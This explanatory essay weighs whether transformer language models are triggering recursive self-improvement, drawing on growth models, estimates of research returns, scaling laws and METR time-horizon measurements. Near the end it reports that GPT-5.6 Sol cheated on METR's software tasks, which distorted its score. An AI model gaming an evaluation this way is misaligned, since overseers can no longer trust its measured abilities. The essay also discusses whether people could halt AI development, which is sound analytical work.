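# Is There Evidence That Transformer Language Models Are Starting an Unstoppable Chain Reaction Toward Superintelligence?

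## The claim and what would count as evidence

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build even better ones. At the end of 2026, researchers and company leaders disagree about whether language models have started such a process and whether it will carry AI far past human ability. In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. In November, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, guessed in an assessment commissioned by Anthropic that AI caused perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration in the company's progress. Later that month, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. Sceptics had already disputed such claims. In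 *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam saw no sign yet that AI progress was speeding up. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues estimated that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, but that it appears to be strengthening.

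### What a transformer does

All current frontier models use the transformer, a neural-network design that predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions, so that the list for "it" can include information from a noun several sentences earlier, and a second operation then reworks each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, thousands of times for a long answer, a computer program or a page of apparent reasoning.

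The model's weights are the numbers that govern these calculations. Training sets them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use, so a model that solves a hard problem on Monday is no better at such problems on Tuesday unless it is given Monday's work again. That work has to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. It can run the code that the model writes, return the error messages, save notes to a file and call the model again, all without changing the weights.

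Developers usually begin with a base model, which they train only to predict text. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits one version of this method with several recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right.

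The word "self" in "self-improvement" is rather loose, because a language model in ordinary use does not rewrite its own weights. In the loop in dispute, a model writes code and runs experiments at a laboratory, people and other models evaluate the results, the laboratory trains a new set of weights, and the new model takes over the old one's work. The generation time is how long one pass through this loop takes.

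Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work, but definitions differ on how much better. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects examples. The philosopher David Chalmers's definition requires the system to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, while the scenario *AI 2027* requires only that it be much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Because there is no agreed technical threshold, a claim that superintelligence is near can be checked only if it comes with a definition.

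### Good's argument and the nuclear comparison

The argument for a runaway process is much older than the transformer. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a still better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected it to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry" and declined to guess how its machine-designed successors would work.

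Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that can design a better one provides a single step, and an explosion requires the later steps to keep up with the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues point out that they may not, if ideas become harder to find or part of the loop becomes a bottleneck. Writing after Good, Chalmers named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Only evidence can show whether anything like that holds in AI research. Good also began with a machine that already surpassed everyone. The 2026 claim begins with models that do part of the work while people do the rest, and his reasoning does not cover that case.

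The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction is even older. Turing (1950) likened most minds to an atomic pile below critical size, because an idea put into one produces on average less than one idea in reply, and the chain of ideas dies out. In a "supercritical" mind, a single idea may set off a whole theory. Turing asked whether a machine could be made supercritical, but he called such comparisons "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than arguments.

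Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, brought in the physicists' number for this, the multiplication factor k. In a pile, k is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. For AI, the equivalent is feedback strength, the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement causes. Suppose researchers find an improvement worth 1 unit. It leads to k more units, those lead to k², and the total is

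1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k), for k below 1.

The total gain is 2 when k = 0.5 and 10 when k = 0.9. If k is above 1, each round's gain is bigger than the last, and the total grows without limit until something such as chips, electricity or ideas runs out.

A loop below the threshold can still be very powerful. At k = 0.9, each human discovery is eventually worth ten times what it would have been worth alone, but the gains fade once people stop supplying discoveries. The speed of a loop depends as much on generation time as on k. Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago, which went critical in December 1942, had a k of only 1.0006, and its neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Doubling at that k takes about 1,150 generations, so each generation lasted roughly a tenth of a second. An AI research loop with the same k and a generation time of six months would need nearly six centuries to double.

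Fermi's experiment also shows that a self-sustaining reaction need not be unstoppable. He ran the pile for 28 minutes with control rods ready to stop it, and an emergency rod had automatically shut it down that morning, before it reached criticality.

Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact. Uranium atoms split in much the same way every time, but each improvement to a line of code has to be a new one. Neutrons also leave the arrangement of uranium and graphite in a pile mostly unchanged, whereas the results of AI research change the conditions for further research. Better models may raise k, and running out of easy ideas may lower it. So k for AI is at best an average over many different kinds of discoveries, and a loop that starts with k above 1 may not stay there.

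### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Much of the disagreement is about what the term means. In a note on the economics paper, two of its co-authors at METR observe that everyone uses it for feedback from model capabilities to model improvements, but that people disagree on what else it requires. Some, including Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk, count any feedback. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's June document, reserve the term for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and add that "We are not there yet". Clark has elsewhere called this the "maximalist" version and distinguished it from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the laboratories' own productivity.

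*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement broadly, applying the term even where humans still do almost all of the work and the gains quickly fizzle out. This is the most practical default, with "strict" added when no human contributes. But recursive self-improvement in this broad sense is very weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found a similar problem in the technical literature, where labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" cover projects with quite different ambitions.

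Progress could stop at many points between assistance and full autonomy. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Cunningham, names three milestones that apply to AI research as to any other sector. At "adequacy", AI could just barely keep the work going without people. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow the work more than removing all the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed it up. A laboratory could pass parity and still depend heavily on human judgment.

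*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the loop can run through agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together, so it does not have to consist of one AI rewriting its own code. The paper also cautions that even well-demonstrated research assistance is not evidence of a sustained and highly autonomous process.

In June 2026 the technology publication Techzine stated the sceptical view bluntly in a reply to Anthropic: "No evidence has emerged of Transformer-based AI models iterating upon themselves." It argued mainly that people had invented the big recent advances in using language models and added them on top of the models. Its examples were agent harnesses, extra computation for reasoning and Anthropic's own standard for connecting models to outside tools. Techzine's claim agrees with what Anthropic says on the strict definition but is hard to defend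 on the broad one, and Techzine partly concedes this by granting that automation is helping the process along. The claim also does not show that the loop will stay weak. Techzine allows that scaling might still produce self-improving AI, and METR's two researchers reviewed the possible bottlenecks and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

### Four questions

The full claim, that transformers are starting an unstoppable chain reaction toward superintelligence, needs a yes to the first three of these questions and a no to the last:

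1. Does AI speed up AI research?
2. Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?
3. Can the transformer design carry it to superintelligence?
4. Can people stop it?

Whether AI is speeding up research depends on uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises a researcher's useful output. One kind of evidence for a speedup would be an experiment in which researchers given AI tools reached sound results sooner than researchers without them. Another would be capability gains too large for added chips and staff to explain, which is the kind of reasoning METR used in November. Evidence against a speedup would be a laboratory whose staff produced far more code while its models improved no faster for the same resources. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the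 true productivity gain, and human code review has become a new bottleneck there. Fast progress alone would not show that AI is speeding up research, because a laboratory that multiplies its computing power can progress quickly without help from AI.

Evidence that the process sustains itself would be a series of models, each of which makes the next improvement with less effort, or makes a larger one, while staff and chips stay level. The criterion in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) is that the gains must persist across a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next. Gains that shrink from round to round unless people keep adding resources would count against this claim. Because the leading laboratories keep adding both chips and staff, researchers can't directly observe what would happen if these stayed level and have to estimate it.

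The slope of a capability chart is a poor guide to whether AI self-improvement amplifies itself. If each gain leads to a further gain k times as large, one unit of improvement grows to a total of 3.4 units after three rounds when k = 0.9, and 4.6 when k = 1.1. Noisy benchmarks could easily hide that gap, even though the first total will level off at 10 and the second will grow without limit. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a formal model to reach the same conclusion, that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. Heavy spending can produce fast progress below the threshold, and a loop can cross the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration. He would estimate, over successive development cycles, how strongly each gain feeds back and how quickly further progress gets harder. In his model, laboratories that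 learn from one another can form a self-amplifying network even when no single laboratory's loop amplifies itself, so a low estimate for one company would not rule out self-amplification across the industry.

**Reaching superintelligence.** Even a self-sustaining loop could level off before superintelligence if the transformer has a ceiling. Evidence against such a ceiling would be continued improvement at the work people still do best, especially choosing which problems matter and which results to trust, in subjects where no program can mark the answers. Evidence for one would be shrinking returns to added computation and data, or gains confined to automatically checkable tasks, which is roughly what Salvaggio suspects is happening. Anthropic considers it unlikely that the trend will stall, but accepts that research judgment might not come from scaling and that progress might then require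 a replacement for the transformer. A ceiling would not necessarily end the chain, because transformer models might help find their replacement, and Good's argument doesn't require later machines to resemble the first. Rapid early progress would not rule out a ceiling, because an S-shaped curve looks like exponential growth before it flattens.

The claim that the chain reaction is unstoppable would gain support if AI systems kept developing successors despite their operators' efforts to halt them, or if laboratories and governments tried to stop and failed because a rival carried on. Pauses that held across competitors would count against it. For now, people control the data centres, chips, electricity and money that training needs. According to Anthropic, a single laboratory can pause immediately, but this mostly changes which laboratory leads. A wider pause needs verification, which is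 difficult because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

People's views on whether AI development can be stopped do not always match their views on whether AI is improving itself. *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Paul Christiano, who expects very rapid progress very soon, has called for a pause. His call makes sense only if a pause can work. Techzine sees no self-improvement at all but calls a pause untenable, arguing that nobody can entirely prevent a laboratory such as China's DeepSeek from developing new models. Rapid progress would leave governments and companies less time to act, but a slow process could be just as hard to halt if they could not agree to stop or check that others had stopped.

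## When a self-improvement loop would run away: the growth models

Economists have long studied this kind of feedback, because new ideas help people find further ideas. Most recent models of AI self-improvement adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In his model, ideas get harder to find, which can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant through the 20th century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Applied to AI, the model shows when a growing supply of machine researchers would more than make up for the growing difficulty of the research.

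### The growth equation

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research work AI can do on a fixed stock of chips. Software here covers training methods, data and harnesses as well as code. Let L be the amount of research labour. In Jones's model, leaving out a constant that sets the units, software improves at the proportional rate

growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 30% unless labour grows to make up for it.

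While people do the research, L depends on hiring. With a constant staff, growth slows as A rises, and steady exponential growth needs an exponentially growing staff. Now suppose that AI does all of the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in the place of L gives

growth rate of A = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β).

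Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is exactly 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the rate falls.

When λ is 1, r is also the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this by counting research papers in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and its first two papers double the software's efficiency. The same chips can now run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish in a month and a half, and progress is accelerating. If it takes six, they need three months, and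 progress is slowing. The threshold is four papers, twice as many as the previous doubling took.

In an example where λ = 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months, each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it. At r = 2 that factor is 0.71, so the doublings take 6, 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months and keep shrinking. The total time converges to 6 / (1 − 0.71), or about 20 months, and under the equation A exceeds every finite level by then. At r = 0.7 the factor is 1.35, so the doublings take 6, 8.1 and 10.9 months, and software keeps improving forever but more and more slowly.

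When AI does all the research, r acts like the multiplication factor k in a nuclear reactor. Software that is 1% better provides 1% more research labour, which eventually makes the software a further r% better.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI research is fully automated by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast human research effort grew. Eth and Davidson relied mostly on analyses by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In image recognition, training efficiency doubled about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, and Epoch's median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divided a typical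 improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates to get an r of 4, which they trust much less.

They then adjusted these numbers upward. Better training combines with better prompting and harnesses, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Efficiency measures also miss new abilities, and accounting for those might plausibly double r again. Their best guess was an r of roughly 1 to 4. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and without them most of the central estimates are only a little above 1.

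Eth and Davidson raise several objections to their own data. The number of people in a field is a crude measure of research effort, since their average quality may change. Epoch's image recognition figures measure the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers that a laboratory can run depends on the computing power needed to use one. The most serious objection is that the number of chips grew throughout the period. Researchers could run more and bigger experiments every year, and each new scale of model offered easy improvements that nobody had looked for before. With a fixed stock of chips, those easy improvements would run out. To allow for this, Eth and Davidson cut their estimate to between 0.5 and 2, with the threshold well inside the range. They also expect r to fall eventually, whatever its value now, because it has to reach zero at the physical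 limits of what software can do on given hardware.

Cunningham and colleagues sharpen the objection about chips by questioning whether a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Researchers usually assume it does when they infer progress in algorithms from whatever improvement added computing power doesn't explain. But Gundlach and colleagues estimated that, for the main phase of training, algorithms improved by 2.5 times a year at the scale of the largest models and by only 1.5 times at small scale. In an extreme case, an improved algorithm would be useless without a bigger computer, and a laboratory with fixed chips would soon stop benefiting from its own discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues also give a possible reply, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. An AI system working with fixed chips would have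 a reason to look for other kinds.

Later estimates of r are similar. Davidson and Thomas Houlden put it at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Chan's 21 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they too describe the evidence as limited and the models as stylised. These figures make a runaway software loop quite plausible but fall well short of establishing one, since a modest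 error in any of them would move r across the threshold.

### More AI researchers or better ones

The growth equation treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. The assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

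Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but the pace of the project depends on the people who do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so less work gets done on each. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for a runaway. A runaway can happen without full automation if the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough.

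Using data on recent progress, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that draw each input at random from its plausible range, software progress runs away in 49% of cases. This isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the model leaves out the computing power that laboratories need for training and experiments. The largest source of uncertainty is the speed of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. Software progress runs away in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs put together.

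In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord draws a different lesson from the same simplification. He says that a model in which A measures efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers grows but their quality stays the same. Because AI could also make itself smarter, he suggests that such models give something like a lower bound. Both points can hold, because a single-number model overstates what extra copies can do where research needs ability they lack, and understates a loop in which ability is also rising.

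### How strong the loop is now

These estimates of r are all for a loop that AI runs largely or wholly by itself. In 2026 people still do much of the work, so Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model adds to research today. They describe the loop as a chain in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of these links. Progress sustains its own acceleration if that product is above 1, and a single weak link can keep it below 1.

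Their rough calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score:

1. **From research to algorithms.** The efficiency of algorithms and the effort going into research have both been growing about threefold a year, so a 1% rise in cumulative effort brings about a 1% rise in efficiency.
2. **From algorithms to capabilities.** Across Epoch's data, tripling the computing power used in training goes with about 7 more ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling the efficiency of algorithms does the same.
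3. **From capabilities to research.** To close the loop, those 7 points would have to triple research effort again, which takes a gain of about 15% per point.

They have no direct measurement of the last link, so they estimate it from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude multiplies their output by about four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, about 0.6 of what the loop needs to run away. If k is 0.6, each unit of outside progress eventually becomes 2.5 units in total.

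The result could change in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if the true uplift were twofold, the return would be only about 4% per point. But published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from threefold to tenfold a year. If the rate is tenfold and research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% estimate exceeds it. The rate of algorithmic improvement is also the main source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations.

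An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the first ten points had multiplied output by 1.4 and the last six had supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent return would be about 17% per point, above the threshold. Nobody has shown that the gains fell this way, but Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of the co-authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. It is reasonable evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about the next few models.

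Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a long acceleration, because the links can weaken again. If an AI system speeds up only one part of training, that part may eventually take almost no time or compute, and further progress then depends on the other parts. Some improvements also have low ceilings. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect the biggest gains where AI can check its results with few resources, as when it makes a model faster to run, and smaller gains where checking takes more, as in designing new architectures. The acceleration could also be narrow, with AI improving rapidly at optimising algorithms but more slowly at the broader work that matters to the economy.

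### Fast progress below the threshold

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down after AI takes over the research, but the speed at the moment of takeover depends on how much labour the AI adds. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems matched expert researchers while using no more computing power than today's systems, the chips of one leading developer could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The first systems to reach that level may need far more computing power. Eth and Davidson give the example of a system that needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. The computing power needed would fall as the software improved.

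Even a much smaller jump would have a large effect. Suppose automation multiplies research labour by 100, λ is 0.5 and r is 0.7. Progress immediately becomes ten times as fast, so a doubling that used to take six months takes 18 days. Each later doubling takes 16% longer than the one before it, so progress slows from the start. Yet each of the first 16 doublings still takes less than six months. Together they take about three years and improve the software about 65,000-fold. At the old pace, three years would have brought a 64-fold improvement.

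Eth and Davidson's own example is more cautious. They guess that full automation might cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software improves about 30-fold in 300 days, which they compare to the best AI systems' current yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. AI progress would therefore continue even if chip purchases paused at that point.

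The sum 1 / (1 − k) also applies to added chips, with r in place of k. At r = 0.7, each doubling of the number of chips eventually gives 3.3 doublings of research labour, or about ten times as much labour.

### Loops through chips and factories

AI could help to improve more than software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. Effective computing power means the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the efficiency of the software. Forethought describes its estimates, given below, as very rough.

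| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Possible growth in effective computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a new model (about 3 months) | 50% | About a trillion times |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Refitting factories and making new chips (many months) | 65% | About a million times |
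| Chip production | Mining, building factories and running them | Building new factories (years) | 80% | About 100,000 times, using energy collected on Earth |

The slower loops are more likely to sustain themselves. Historically, each doubling of research on computing hardware produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. The argument for chip production is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so any improvement in the design of either pushes the loop above the threshold, unless raw materials become much harder to extract. Forethought estimates a 75% chance of acceleration for software and chip technology together and a 90% chance for all three loops, not counting the effects of regulation and conflict.

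An r below 1 for software would therefore not rule out an intelligence explosion. Forethought describes a scenario in which neither software nor chip technology is enough, but adding chip production makes an explosion possible. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and later becomes extremely fast, so people could see the explosion coming years ahead. It would also need far more than a language model that writes code, since robots would have to do the physical work of an entire supply chain.

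Money is a quicker route from better AI to more chips. In the fullest model by Cunningham and colleagues, more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. The loops' contributions add up, so together they can cross the threshold even if none does alone. The strength of this link is hard to measure because laboratories fund most of their expansion with investors' money, and investors respond to their own expectations as well as to what a model earns.

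### Generation time and the vertical asymptote

In the standard growth equation, anything faster than exponential growth reaches a vertical asymptote, where A becomes infinite at a finite date. In the example with r = 2, this happens near month 20. Ord argues that such growth is considerably harder to reach than these models imply. He traces the asymptote to the assumptions that the growth rate follows a power of A and that improvement is continuous.

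Whether a curve has an asymptote depends on the total time A takes to climb through all the small steps on its way to infinity. If that total is finite, there is an asymptote. The total is finite when A improves at a speed of A², but not when it improves at a speed of A × log A, where the time per step shrinks too slowly. Growth is then doubly exponential, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially. For example, a quantity that starts at 10 and is squared every year goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Such growth overtakes every exponential curve but is still finite on every date. It might occur if each AI researcher benefited slightly from the work of all the others. As long as improvement is continuous, though, the class of curves between exponential growth and an asymptote is very narrow, and Ord says it would be little more than a footnote.

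It becomes much wider once the growth model includes generation time. An improved AI model can't help with research until someone has trained it, so AI improves in steps. If every pass around the loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of passes fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite by that date, however large the gains are. Even a gain of A² on each pass, which would produce an asymptote in continuous time, gives doubly exponential growth.

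An asymptote therefore needs passes that shrink toward zero fast enough. Passes of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2 years, so infinitely many of them fit into that time. Passes of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about infinitely many steps. The only other requirement is that the gains add up without bound, which they can do even if each one is tiny and smaller than the last. Even very large gains per pass don't produce an asymptote if the passes shrink slightly too slowly.

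In the example with r = 2, after three doublings, or about 13 months, the next doubling is due in 2.1 months, less than the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model. To keep up that pace, each new model would have to be more than twice as good as the last, or training would have to get faster. Eth and Davidson expect training to get faster. For example, if algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could train a model with ten times the effective computing power in a third of the time. They conclude that training time would probably delay a software explosion rather than prevent it.

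Ord accepts that generations could become much shorter but thinks it highly unlikely that their length could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite its own harness in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes if its weights stayed the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would come in phases. Growth would start as an exponential at the speed of human research, then become faster than exponential as AI took over and the generations shortened. Once the generations reached their minimum length, growth would be exponential again, but much steeper. Eventually it would level off, perhaps because of limits in the chips, the data or the neural-network design, and possibly far below the highest intelligence that physics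 allows.

This makes an intelligence explosion less extreme in theory, but it is a weak argument that one would be manageable. Few people who use these models expect A to become infinite, and Ord points out that a loop that made research ten times as fast would produce a decade of progress each year. Some measures can also become infinite without anything remarkable happening. For example, if a system's success rate on a set of tasks rises to 100%, the average time between its failures becomes infinite, although other systems may still be far more capable.

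Ord's analysis also implies that the start of an explosion would not show whether growth was heading for an asymptote. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the start of one, but if the pattern continued, growth would never reach it. Whether a curve has an asymptote depends on its whole course, so a measured loop strength above 1 is evidence only for the range over which it was measured. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

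## What scaling laws and public capability records show

Public data allow a first check on whether AI capabilities are improving faster than before. These data include the test results of released models going back to 2019 and measurements of how language models' predictions improve with computing power.

### Scaling laws

A base model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of the compute used in training:

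loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05).

The exponent is so small that ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11%, and halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. Training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, according to a study cited in *METR Time Horizons*. At fourfold a year, a millionfold increase takes ten years, and a second halving would need another millionfold increase. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues later added a minimum loss to the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), because no model, however good, can predict text perfectly.

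A scaling law describes how loss falls as developers pay for more compute. It does not include any effect of lower loss on the amount of compute, so even decades of smooth scaling would not be evidence of a chain reaction. If a laboratory keeps its methods and budget the same, its next model will have the same loss as its last one, which corresponds to k = 0 in the nuclear comparison. Feedback can come only from outside the law, through the revenue that models earn or the help they give researchers.

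Small falls in loss can still bring large gains in ability. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are either easy or unpredictable, so it barely changes when a model starts getting the decisive step of an argument right. Errors also compound over long tasks. If a model makes a fatal mistake on 1% of steps, its chance of completing 69 steps is 0.99^69, or about 50%. At 0.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138 steps. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% can therefore double the length of task that a model can handle, although loss is not the same as the error rate per step.

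Loss can also miss most of the progress in a model's capabilities. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its base models, which it called log-perplexity. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after the prediction stage and from the shift to models that reason at length. The loss then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and again for the next internal model. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. If the fall is real, the prediction stage has begun to contribute to progress again, but the graph doesn't show how much of the fall came from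 bigger budgets and how much from better methods.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most arguments about the speed of AI progress rely on a chart of what models can do rather than on loss. METR introduced the chart in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which measures a model's ability by how long skilled people take to do the tasks it can complete.

METR first collects software and reasoning tasks that a program can score, and pays people with relevant expertise to attempt them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, as emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. The models then try the same tasks without a time limit. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which can be written as

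chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s),

where t is the length of the task, s describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. At t = h the chance is exactly one half. A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, since it may finish in minutes what takes a person a day and a half.

The length of task a model is said to manage depends heavily on the choice of 50% as the required success rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours for 50% success and one hour for 80%. A curve through those two points reaches 90% only for tasks of about 13 minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% standard doesn't address reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems. He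 is right that 50% is a low standard, but it can still show whether progress is accelerating, provided it stays the same from year to year.

The tasks are also tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR itself lists: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks penalise mistakes or require using a scarce resource sparingly. Witkin also argues that METR timed too few people and drew too many of them from its own circles.

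By early 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, it needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves, and Opus 4.6 was solving some of the hardest ones. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, so METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had reached "at least" 16 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then cheated on so many tasks that its estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the cheating (The Decoder, *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). METR considered none of these values reliable.

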